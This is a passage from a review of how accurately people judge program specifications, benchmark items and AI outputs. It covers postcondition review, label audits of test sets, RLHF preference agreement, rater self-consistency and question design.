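The participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of 26% and a false-pass rate of 51%. These rates exclude 20 survey submissions from people who did not meet the entry conditions or failed attention checks, and 18 answers that took less than 20 seconds. Including them would probably have made the results worse.

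Suppose a model writes 100 postconditions, and 90 are correct. A reviewer who performs like the average participant will approve about 67 of the correct ones and 5 of the incorrect ones. About 7% of the approved postconditions are then faulty, compared with 10% before the review. For this small improvement, the reviewer rejects about 23 correct postconditions.

Only 10% of the participants who saw an incorrect postcondition for one function spotted the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect postcondition goes through the first list, collects every value that is also in the second list and appears once in the result, and requires the sorted collection to equal the result. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. But the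 postcondition collects 1 twice from the first list, giving [1, 1], and so rejects the function's result.

The pattern is sometimes reversed. For a function that matches parentheses, 82% recognised the incorrect postcondition as incorrect, but only 18% accepted the correct one. The 719 usable answers were spread over 52 postconditions, so each percentage is based on only about 14 people and is imprecise. Even so, these figures show that results for individual postconditions can differ widely from the 49% average.

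Kaufman and colleagues set out to test whether explanations help. For each postcondition, they prepared four comments in plain English: one that matched it exactly, one too strict, one too loose, and one wrong in both directions. A fifth version had no comment. They preregistered the prediction that comments would improve accuracy, but even comments that matched exactly did not. People who saw a comment that was too loose were right 54.3% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw an exact one. With no comment, people were right 62.7% of the time.

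Participants' accuracy had no detectable link to their years of programming, skill in Python or experience writing assertions. They were also about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Response time was a better indicator of accuracy, since people who correctly rejected a postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

In a follow-up, 10 other programmers judged postconditions for five of the same functions while explaining their reasoning aloud. They gave 11 wrong answers out of 50, or 22%. In the main survey, about 44% of answers for those five functions were wrong, given the same proportions of correct and incorrect postconditions. The groups are small, and everybody in the follow-up had an exact comment to read, although such comments had not helped in the survey. Still, the gap suggests that part of the survey's error rate came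 from how people worked, since it is harder to skim a problem while explaining it to a researcher. For seven of the 11 wrong answers, the person had relied at least partly on a hunch.

The functions were short and self-contained, and the models that wrote the postconditions are several generations old. Current models make fewer mistakes, so fewer bad postconditions reach a reviewer. The share that reviewers catch may not change, however, and the remaining mistakes could well be harder to see.

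### The rates side by side

The table gives each rate with its denominator.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodler and colleagues, second study | 23 students | Queries and own test cases about an ontology | About 1% to 3% of all answers (derived) |
| Rodler and colleagues, first study | 29 students | Own test cases about an ontology | 10% of positive, 24% of negative test cases |
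| Ruthruff and colleagues, gradebook | 20 students, not programmers | Spreadsheet values | 9% of "correct" marks, 6% of "incorrect" marks |
| Ruthruff and colleagues, payroll | The same 20 | Spreadsheet values | 21% of "correct" marks, 3% of "incorrect" marks |
| Honfi and Micskei | 54 students | Generated tests | 33% of faulty tests, 25% of correct ones (medians) |
| Honfi and Micskei, with replication | 106 students | Generated tests | 20% (median) |
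| Staats, Hong and colleagues | 30 users | Inferred invariants | 26% to 59% of incorrect, 9% to 32% of correct invariants |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | Postconditions from language models | 51% of incorrect, 26% of correct postconditions |
| Siu, Leahy and Mann | 62 people | Formal specifications | 55% of all answers |
| Jahangirova and colleagues | 39 people | Which flaw an assertion has, if any | 71% of all answers |

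### Why the rates differ so much

The error rates differ partly because some cover only faulty items, which people generally misjudge more often than correct ones, while others cover all answers. This cannot be the main reason, because programmers misjudged 26% of the correct postconditions and students misjudged 25% of the correct generated tests. Both figures are about ten times the rate for ontology queries, where the correct answer could be yes or no.

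The work needed to find the answer probably matters more. The ontology students could look it up. Spreadsheet users had to do some calculation to check whether a particular number was right, but only for a single case. Someone who judges an invariant or a postcondition has to consider every input the program might receive, and overlooking one is enough to make the verdict wrong. Error rates rise in roughly that order, from a few per cent for the ontology students, to 5% to 23% for spreadsheet users, to between a quarter and a half for people judging invariants or postconditions. No experiment has given the same people all three kinds of task, so the ordering is an inference from separate studies. It is still a more sensible guide than an average of the table for a builder who has no measurements yet.

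The way researchers choose items raises some error rates. An experiment on telling good postconditions from bad ones needs many bad ones that aren't obvious, and half of the postconditions in the survey were incorrect by design. In ordinary work, many items are so plainly right or wrong that nobody would misjudge them. Spreadsheet users, in contrast, chose which cells to mark and could skip any they were unsure about, which probably made their error rates lower than if they had been required to judge every cell.

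Random guessing is wrong about 67% of the time with three options and 50% of the time with two. The error rates of 71% for classifying flaws in assertions and 51% for incorrect postconditions are therefore both close to chance, and the gap between them mostly reflects the number of options.

The fall in error rates between the two ontology studies, and the lower rate among programmers who reasoned aloud, suggest that preparation and care matter a good deal. Knowing the subject may help too. In the second ontology study, more than 85% of the students found every fault in the ontology about a university, a place they all knew, but only 57% did so in the one about IT. Rodler and colleagues give prior knowledge as a possible reason and say that it needs more research. General programming experience, however, made no detectable difference when people judged postconditions.

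Participants in these studies all checked programs, spreadsheets or specifications that someone else had written. Programmers debugging their own code know far more about what it is for, but they may still hold the misconception that produced the bug, which would also lead them to answer the debugger's questions wrongly. These studies cannot show which effect is stronger.

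## Error rates when people label data and compare AI outputs

People who label data usually answer easier questions than people who check programs. They may be asked which animal is in a photograph or whether a film review is favourable. Most of these questions have a correct answer, so researchers can recheck the labels and count the errors. When people say which of two AI outputs is better, there is often nothing to check the answer against, so researchers usually report how often people agree.

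### Label errors in standard test sets

A test set is a collection of labelled examples that researchers use to score machine learning models. If a label is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. One of them, QuickDraw, contains 50 million sketches, too many for people to recheck, so the researchers used an algorithm to choose which examples people should check.

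For each dataset, a model predicted the label of every example. The algorithm compared these predictions with the existing labels to estimate how often labellers confused one class with another, such as tigers with cheetahs, and therefore how many labels were wrong. It then flagged that many examples, choosing those where the model most strongly favoured a different label.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether each flagged example matched the existing label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. In the two largest datasets, workers judged only a random sample of the flagged examples. The researchers counted the existing label as an error unless at least three of the five workers chose it.

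On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. The resulting error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw. For ImageNet the rate was 5.83%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images.

Northcutt and colleagues call their average a lower bound, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. But their definition of an error is broad. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, 597 were images that most workers thought matched both labels, and workers reached no majority on another 598. That leaves 1,721 images, or 3.4% of the test set, whose label most workers rejected. The difference is larger for IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Its published error rate is 2.9%, but workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 reviews counted as errors. Only 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the set, clearly had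 the wrong label.

Northcutt and colleagues also found that some corrections were wrong even when all five workers had agreed on them.

### Audits of questions written by experts

Newer benchmarks for language models consist of hard questions and reference answers written by specialists. Other specialists are needed to recheck them, and they have found much higher error rates than those for labeled photographs.

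The best-studied example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then rechecked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and its worked solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which showed where they consistently disagreed with the reference answer. A second group of experts made the final decision. Two teams independently proposed corrections for items that could be repaired.

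Of the items, 668 (27%) passed unchanged, 1,143 (46%) needed revision and 689 (28%) remained unresolved. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, so the 46% is not the share of answers that were wrong.

The effect of the revisions on models' scores gives a better estimate of the share of faulty items. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 percentage points on the items whose question or answer had changed, and by 10.0 points on the full set. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up 10.0/38.0, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models with published scores. So about a quarter of the items had a faulty question or answer, and there may be more among the unresolved ones.

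Among the items that did not pass unchanged, most questions were sound but only about half of the answers were. One wrong answer was to a question about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The reference answer was less than 100%, on the grounds of small numerical differences between hardware operations. The correct answer is exactly 100%, because in theory the two models' probabilities are identical.

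These figures do not mean that experts get a quarter of their own questions wrong. The makers of HLE kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, and a model "fails" any question with a wrong reference answer unless it happens to make the same mistake. If a fraction $e$ of the submitted questions have wrong answers, and models miss a fraction $m$ of the sound ones, the share of wrong answers among the questions that survive is

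$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)\,m}$$

With $e$ at 5% and $m$ at 10%, this comes to 34%, so a modest error rate among the question writers could produce a rate like the one FutureHouse reported.

By the same formula, when a strong model takes a flawed test, most of its apparent errors will be errors in the test. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six physics benchmarks, with each question going to someone who worked in that subfield. For four benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had been marked wrong. For the other two, they looked at every question they had the expertise to judge.

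Across all six benchmarks, the physicists traced 308 apparent model errors to their source. In 194 cases (63%) the question or reference answer was faulty, and in 95 (31%) an automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The other 19 cases (6%) were real mistakes by the model.

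The 63% is a share of apparent model errors, and the share of faulty questions must be calculated separately for each benchmark. In the physics part of HLE, 86 of 202 questions (43%) were flawed. This is a minimum, because the physicists did not check questions that the model had answered "correctly", and some of those may also have wrong reference answers. In CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, 30 of 50 problems (60%) were flawed.

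The physicists found flaws in 21 of the 56 problems they examined from CritPt, a set of research-level problems. The official answers to CritPt are not public, so these flaws must be in the questions. One problem required the energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Whoever writes such a question probably has one convention in mind and doesn't notice that they haven't stated it.

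| Audit | Items | Share at fault | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Ten test sets | 3.3% on average | Labels, including ambiguous items |
| FutureHouse | HLE, chemistry and biology | About 30% | Answers |
| Zhai and colleagues | HLE, all subjects | About 26% (derived), with others unresolved | Mostly answers |
| Ansari and colleagues | HLE, physics | At least 43% | Questions and answers |
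| Ansari and colleagues | CMT-Benchmark | 60% | Questions and answers |
| Ansari and colleagues | CritPt, 56 problems | 38% | Questions |

Audits miss errors too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that takes less work than a full audit. It flags questions for review based on statistical patterns in how different models score on them. Reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the 50 questions flagged per benchmark. Among the flagged questions, one expert found 16 faulty ones that an earlier team had missed when cleaning up the same material. Some reference answers treated depreciation at a constant rate as a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage.

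### How often people agree on which output is better

People still quote the agreement rates for preference labels reported in early papers on RLHF. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), hired labellers comparing summaries of online posts agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) reported 73% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data and 77% among a separate group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers.

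People choosing at random between two options agree half the time, so these agreement rates are less impressive than they look. Agreement would be 73% if everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. It could also be 73% if people had firm but differing preferences. Estimating accuracy from agreement therefore requires further assumptions about whether people disagree because they are choosing at random or because their preferences differ.

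Later agreement rates are no higher, even for experts judging work in their own field. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on tasks from professional jobs, and people from each occupation compare the results with a human professional's work without knowing which is which. These experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The tasks are much harder to judge than summaries of online posts, so the similar rate does not mean that the experts were only as careful or skilled as the people who judged the summaries.

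Many developers publish no error rate. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, cite a review which found that most major RLHF papers leave out agreement statistics. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard methods treat a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote, so the training data often doesn't show how much labelers disagreed either.

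### Whether people agree with themselves

Two people may disagree because their tastes differ, but taste is a poor explanation when one person gives different answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many preference labels do not record a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people often answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

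To test this, they looked for people who had scored similar items more than once in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, in which 1,500 people talked with language models and scored the replies. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports 68,371 scored replies in 8,011 conversations. People moved a slider between "terrible" and "perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which they could not see. The other was PluriHarms, in which people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI system to comply with a request.

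The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical lists. They paired prompts that the same person had rated if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset.

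By this measure, the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms participant on 36.7%. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few careless people.

The researchers matched PRISM pairs by prompt, not by reply, so the PRISM figure doesn't measure how often people contradicted themselves. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that participants scored replies from up to four models to the same opening prompt. Someone who gives a good reply 85 and a poor one 40 is following the study's instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs more closely and found that 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies.

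The robustness checks support the same conclusion. The share of inconsistent pairs was 54.0% at a prompt similarity of 0.6 and 54.8% for identical prompts. If the scores differed because people were unstable, more similar prompts should have produced fewer inconsistencies. They did not, as one would expect if people were reacting mainly to the replies.

The counts are also hard to reconcile. The main results list 136 of 683 pairs as inconsistent (20%), while an appendix lists 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The median of 56.4% fits the appendix's 55%.

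The strongest evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words, and one to a real but unsettled view.

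These classifications are the researchers' interpretations. A participant may have scored the greeting relative to the other replies on the screen, in which case 10 might mean "worst of the four". Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, the 44 cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves when they see the same reply again. Anyone relying on such scores would most need to know that rate.

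PluriHarms has no replies that could complicate the comparison, but its evidence comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues regard four of these pairs as different in meaning. For example, one prompt asks how adults win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asks about teenagers aged 14 to 16. The researchers expected people to rate the first as more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings, the person had scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected.

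The other three pairs each contain the same request in different words, so they are a fairer test. Of these paired ratings, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. On two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, 11% of people gave ratings more than 15 points apart. On two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 42% did, including one person who rated one request 100 and the other 0.

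Most people seem to have been fairly steady, while a minority changed their answers drastically. About 29% of pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% differed by more than 30. Ordinary imprecision with a slider can't explain both figures. If each rating varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 29% of pairs would differ by more than 15 points, but only 3% would differ by more than 30.

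Inconsistency may also affect group verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. The half who varied less rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Leaving out the half who varied more changed the majority verdict of five-person samples on 18.6% of prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and people who notice the differences will also vary more, so discarding people's ratings based on this measure alone would be risky.

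Kirk and colleagues tested more directly whether people agree with themselves. They invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four models side by side. After each set of conversations, participants ranked the models and scored them from 0 to 100. The top-scoring model was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Across the full rankings, the average correlation between the two orders (Kendall's tau) was 0.57, which means that about 79% of pairs were in the same order if there were no ties.

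A person who judges the same conversations twice in one sitting, by two methods, reverses their preference on about one pair in five. Three of the four models were versions of the same small Llama model, which must have made many of the choices close. Even so, this 79% self-agreement is not far above the rates at which different people agreed with each other in the early RLHF papers. Some of the disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals being inconsistent.

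### When experts disagree

Expertise should help most where the stakes are high and training is standardised, and Jafari and colleagues tested this in mental health. They wrote 90 messages that a distressed person might send to an AI system, covering problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, and had four language models reply to each one. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on examples. They then rated all 360 replies on eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written them. Afterwards, each psychiatrist explained in an interview how they had made their judgements.

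The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters or noise. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. On the scale for how clearly a reply set out the limits of what an AI can do, a second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.20, which means the raters agreed less than they would by chance.

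Raters disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where ratings differed from the reply's average by about 0.60 points, and least about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where the figure was 0.46. The gap is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale, so a few especially difficult topics cannot explain the low agreement.

Most of the disagreement about an AI's limits came from different standards. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 on this scale. Another used scores of 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 replies that this psychiatrist scored 4, the stricter one scored 163 as 2. In the interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that users were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be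 therapy.

Jafari and colleagues attribute this disagreement to differences in professional outlook that more training could not remove. They describe one psychiatrist as concerned above all with avoiding harm, another with keeping the person engaged, and the third with cultural context. One of them said, "There's no blood test for a good response." On this view, the average of the three ratings does not reflect any one psychiatrist's judgement.

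The explanation is convincing for the scale on an AI's limits, but that scale uses a single score for two questions: whether a reply contains an explicit reminder of those limits, and whether it should. The psychiatrists would presumably have agreed on the first, which is a matter of fact, while the second depends on their outlook. Part of the disagreement therefore reflects how the scale was written.

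The case is weaker for the other scales. Jafari and colleagues argue that the strict psychiatrist was consistent because they rated the replies as both less helpful and more harmful than the others did. But in the paper's methods section 5 is the best score on every scale, while in its results a high score on the harm scales means more harm. If the methods section is right, the strict psychiatrist rated the replies as less harmful than the others did, and the argument fails.

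The psychiatrists had low reliability on scales, but they might have disagreed less if asked which of two replies was better. If one rater always gives a point less than another, the intraclass correlation falls, but both would choose the same reply from any pair. This matters for RLHF, which usually relies on comparisons. The argument doesn't apply to the scale on an AI's limits, because someone who gives almost every reply a 2 has hardly ranked them.

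The study also cannot separate differences in outlook from ordinary error, because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once and we don't know how often they would have rated the same reply differently a second time. Interviews held after the ratings show that each psychiatrist had a coherent view of good care, but they could still have applied it inconsistently across 360 replies.

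## Which questions people get wrong, and how to ask better ones

The psychiatrists disagreed about an AI's limits partly because they had to answer two questions with a single score. Question wording causes errors in simpler tasks too, and designers can change it more easily than people's knowledge or patience.

### Negation and nesting

About two thirds of the faulty test cases in the ontology studies had a complicated logical structure. This alone doesn't show that complexity causes errors, because many of the correct test cases may have been complicated too. Rodler and colleagues therefore gave the students from their first study a separate exercise on paper. Each student saw ten logical statements, some in English and some in a formal notation, and rated how strongly they believed in each of three possible translations. The correct translation got an average rating of 0.95 for statements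 whose structure two experts had classed as easy, and 0.55 for those they had classed as hard.

Students had trouble with nested expressions and with statements containing "not", particularly when it came before a compound expression. For example, "UndergradStudent SubClassOf not (hasDegree some Degree)" means that no undergraduate has a degree. To check it, a person has to picture everything that has at least one degree, then everything else, and then ask whether all undergraduates are in the second group.

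### A score for difficulty

From these results, Rodler and colleagues built a model that estimates how likely people are to understand a query. It works outwards from the innermost part of a statement and gives each expression a complexity:

| Expression | Complexity |
|---|---|
| A named class, such as Student | 1 |
| "not" before a named class | 1.25 |
| "p some Z" (has relation p to at least one Z), where Z is a named class | 1 + 1 = 2 |
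| "p some (...)", with a compound expression in the brackets | 2 + the complexity of that expression |
| "not" before a compound expression | 2 × the complexity of that expression |
| Two expressions joined by "and" or "or" | Usually the product of their complexities |

A statement's score is 1 divided by the product of the complexities of its sides. A query's score is the product of its statements' scores. The easiest queries score 1, and the hardest come close to 0.

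In "X SubClassOf not (p some Z)", the left side is a named class with complexity 1. On the right, "p some Z" has complexity 2, and the "not" doubles it to 4:

$$\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{1}{2\times(1+1)}=0.25$$

Designers can also use the model to compare two ways of asking the same thing. They could express "neither a student nor an employee" as "not (Student or Employee)", which scores 0.5, or as "(not Student) and (not Employee)", which scores 0.64.

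To test the model, the researchers gave each of the 23 students from their second study a description of a university and 25 statements to mark true or false. The description contained every answer. The statements had 51 structures, with model scores from 0.05 to 1. Across these structures, the scores correlated at 0.36 with the share of correct answers, 0.52 with the students' confidence, and −0.70 with how difficult they found the statements.

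A correlation of 0.36 means the scores account for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since there were only about 11 answers per structure. Even so, the model is better at predicting how hard a question feels than whether people get it right. People may slow down on questions that look hard and make mistakes on ones that look easy.

The scores are good enough to help a designer choose between two wordings, or split a large set of questions into an easier and a harder half. In the test, the two halves differed significantly in accuracy. But a designer can't use the scores to identify which individual answers to distrust.

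A score also differs from the probability of a correct answer, because someone who understands nothing can guess right half the time on true-or-false questions. If people understood a quarter of the statements that score 0.25 and guessed on the rest, they would get 62.5% right. This may be why the model tended to underestimate the students. Its predictions were most reliable for statements that scored close to 1, which the students understood very well.

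### Unfamiliar subjects and unrecognisable examples

The students in the second ontology study did better on questions about the university than on questions about IT, which suggests that knowing the subject helps. Knowing the notation may help less. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, asked 50 people to choose the right regular expression for each of four tasks. A regular expression is a pattern that tells a program which strings of text to accept. People who used them regularly were right about 44% of the time, compared with 39% for both occasional users and people who had never used them. The groups were small, but a large advantage for the regular users would probably have shown up.

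Expertise cannot help when an example has no recognisable content. Lang and Baum reported in *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used* (1992) that their attempt to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits had failed for this reason. Their algorithm could generate its own images for a person to label. An algorithm of this kind can find the boundary between 5s and 7s by blending an image of each and having a person label the result. Each label halves the range where the boundary could lie, so ten labels narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. But an image midway between a 5 and a 7 is a blur, and people could not label such images reliably.

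The most informative questions were therefore the ones people were least able to answer. Choosing from a stock of real images avoids most of the problem, although the search may take longer. Another option is to show the person the whole series of blends and ask where the 5 stops looking like a 5.

### Rare faults and long sessions

People searching images miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It occurs, for instance, in laboratory versions of luggage screening when few bags contain a target.

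One likely reason is that a suspicious sign is weaker evidence of a fault when faults are rare. Suppose an odd feature is ten times as common in a program's faulty outputs as in its correct ones. If half of all outputs are faulty, an output with this feature has a 91% chance of being faulty. If one output in a hundred is faulty, the chance is only 9%. A checker who judges by these probabilities would flag the output when faults are common and pass it when they are rare.

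The effect may not be as strong when people read code, but it is a reason to be careful with error rates from experiments that contain many faults. Half of the postconditions in the survey of Python programmers were incorrect, so people who review a system that is nearly always right might miss an even larger share of its faults. The effect is less of a problem for a debugger that tries to halve its list of possible causes with each question, because "no" is the correct answer to about half of its questions.

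Long sessions also cause trouble, although the evidence is anecdotal. In *Pilot Studies on Debugging Oracle Assistants*, Spafford and Viravan (1993) watched 14 expert programmers debug a C program with more than 4,300 executable lines. Two of them had to go through the program's execution routine by routine, saying each time whether its state was correct. They forgot their earlier answers and sometimes could not judge values that they had already called wrong. Both tried several times to stop the questions, which they considered pointless. Their answers led them to the faulty location, but they ignored it until a later hint showed that their repairs had side effects. Boredom and overloaded memory could explain these problems as well as tiredness could. The researchers dealt with the forgetting by reminding the programmers of their earlier answers.

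### Why plausible mistakes get through

In the regular expression study, the 50 people saw four candidate expressions for each task and could also answer that none was right or that they were unsure. For one task, recognising valid calendar dates, every candidate was wrong. Only 13 people noticed, while 5 were unsure and 32 chose a faulty expression.

The most popular choice, with 19 votes, mixes up the lengths of the months, so it accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. Anyone who saw "04/31/2026" on a list of accepted dates would object, but the expression itself is a long string of brackets and digits that looks as if it accounts for month lengths correctly.

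People can accept an item after a brief look, but to reject it they have to find something wrong. Suppose a faulty rule gives the wrong result in 10% of the cases a person might think of. Someone who checks five cases and judges each one correctly will still accept the rule 59% of the time, because none of the five exposes the fault. They will reject a correct rule only if they misjudge a case. If they misjudge 2% of cases, this will happen only about 10% of the time in five checks.

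This would explain why people were more likely to pass an incorrect invariant or postcondition than to reject a correct one. There may still be fewer false passes than false alarms, as in the earlier example where 90 of the 100 postconditions were correct. False passes outnumber false alarms when faults are common and people miss a large share of them.

People also tend not to notice when they have accepted something wrong. In the first ontology study, the students were 83% confident on average that they had identified the faults, but only 34% had. Those who failed were slightly more confident than those who succeeded. Showing students the right answer didn't help much. When the debugger kept the correct explanation visible in its list, 5 of 14 students found it, compared with 5 of 15 when it didn't.

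### Asking about examples instead of rules

If people overlook the cases that would expose a fault, a tool can look for those cases and show them. Prasad and colleagues built such a tool, called pick. The user describes what they want in English, and a language model proposes formal versions of it, typically four. The tool finds where the versions disagree and shows the user two examples at a time to accept or reject. Each verdict counts for or against every version, and two verdicts against a version eliminate it. The process ends when one version has enough support or none remains.

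The researchers compared pick with choosing directly from a list. There were 50 people in each group, and some of those who used pick could see the candidates while they judged examples. The tasks covered regular expressions and access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what with a file or system. The table shows the share of people who reached the right result:

| Task | Chose from a list | Used pick, candidates visible | Used pick, candidates hidden |
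|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Judging examples gave better results on every task, although the differences for variable names and the technology policy were not statistically significant. Seeing the candidates made no significant difference.

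The result for calendar dates somewhat overstates how well the tool helps users spot faults. The right outcome in that task was to eliminate every candidate, and in the access-control tasks pick users were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every candidate even when one was correct. They were therefore more willing to reject candidates in general, as well as better at spotting faults. For most purposes, wrongly rejecting every candidate is better than accepting a faulty one, because a user left with no candidate knows that something has gone wrong, while a user who picks a faulty policy may not find out for months.

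Prasad and colleagues also tried the tool with linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. Crowdworkers, who did not need to know the notation, judged sequences of coloured lights and reached the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in the notation wrote correct formulas for the same descriptions 43% and 44% of the time. The crowdworkers had an easier task, because the tool's candidates always included a correct formula, whereas the trained people had to write one from scratch. Still, the result shows that people can help select a formula they might not be able to read.

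People can still get easy questions wrong. The crowdworkers who succeeded needed a median of 8 to 16 verdicts, depending on the task. If a person misjudges one example in ten, independently each time, there is a 42% chance that at least two of their first 14 verdicts will wrongly count against the correct candidate.

Davis, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *TerzoN*, tried a related idea with 14 professional software engineers. Their tool runs a program on up to 1,000 generated inputs and lists the results, and the engineer clicks to mark any of them right or wrong. Engineers can also write rules that every output must satisfy. The engineers exposed 31 of 42 bugs with TerzoN and 18 of 42 with fast-check, a popular tool that relies on such rules. TerzoN also has a different interface, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the kind of question. The 15-minute limit also cut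 off 11 of the 21 fast-check tasks but only 6 of the 21 TerzoN tasks.

TerzoN also compares the engineers' rules with their verdicts on examples, and reported contradictions 25 times. One engineer had marked an output of "not a number" as wrong, then wrote a rule that outputs must not be less than zero. "Not a number" passes this rule because the computer evaluates "is it less than zero?" as false. The mistake was in the rule, and comparing it with the earlier verdict revealed this.

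Davis and colleagues expected engineers to find it easier to recognise a useful test than to invent one. In the second ontology study, students took about 90 seconds to answer a query and 140 seconds to write a test case, but made mistakes equally often, which suggests that recognition saves time but does not necessarily prevent errors. The size of the question may matter more. When four of the Purdue programmers asked the program's maintainer to confirm their conclusions, 16 of their 24 decisions about what the fault was, where it was or how to repair it were wrong. All 23 of their smaller judgements, such as whether a value was correct, were right. However, the true error rate for such judgements could still be as high as about 12%, and the 23 include only those that the programmers chose to mention.

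### What to tell the person who answers

The Purdue researchers had expected programmers to judge better if they had more information. They tested this on a fault in which the program failed to reset a pointer, a stored memory address, before freeing the memory. Two programmers worked under each condition:

| Help | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both repairs had side effects | 2 to 2.5 hours |
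| The maintainer answered questions from the next room | One correct repair, one failure | 3.5 hours for the correct repair |
| The maintainer sat beside them, asked questions and gave hints | Both correct | About 2.5 hours |
| Written hints, all at the start | Both repairs had side effects | 3.5 to 4 hours |
| Hints and questions at chosen moments | Both correct | 2.75 to 3.25 hours |

The programmers who received all the hints at once did no better than those who received none, and took about twice as long. They ignored the hints for roughly two hours and never used the one that pointed to the routine they needed. Timing mattered for the maintainer's help too. He mentioned an important condition in his introduction, and both programmers forgot it. When he repeated it while they were working on the repair, they considered it vital.

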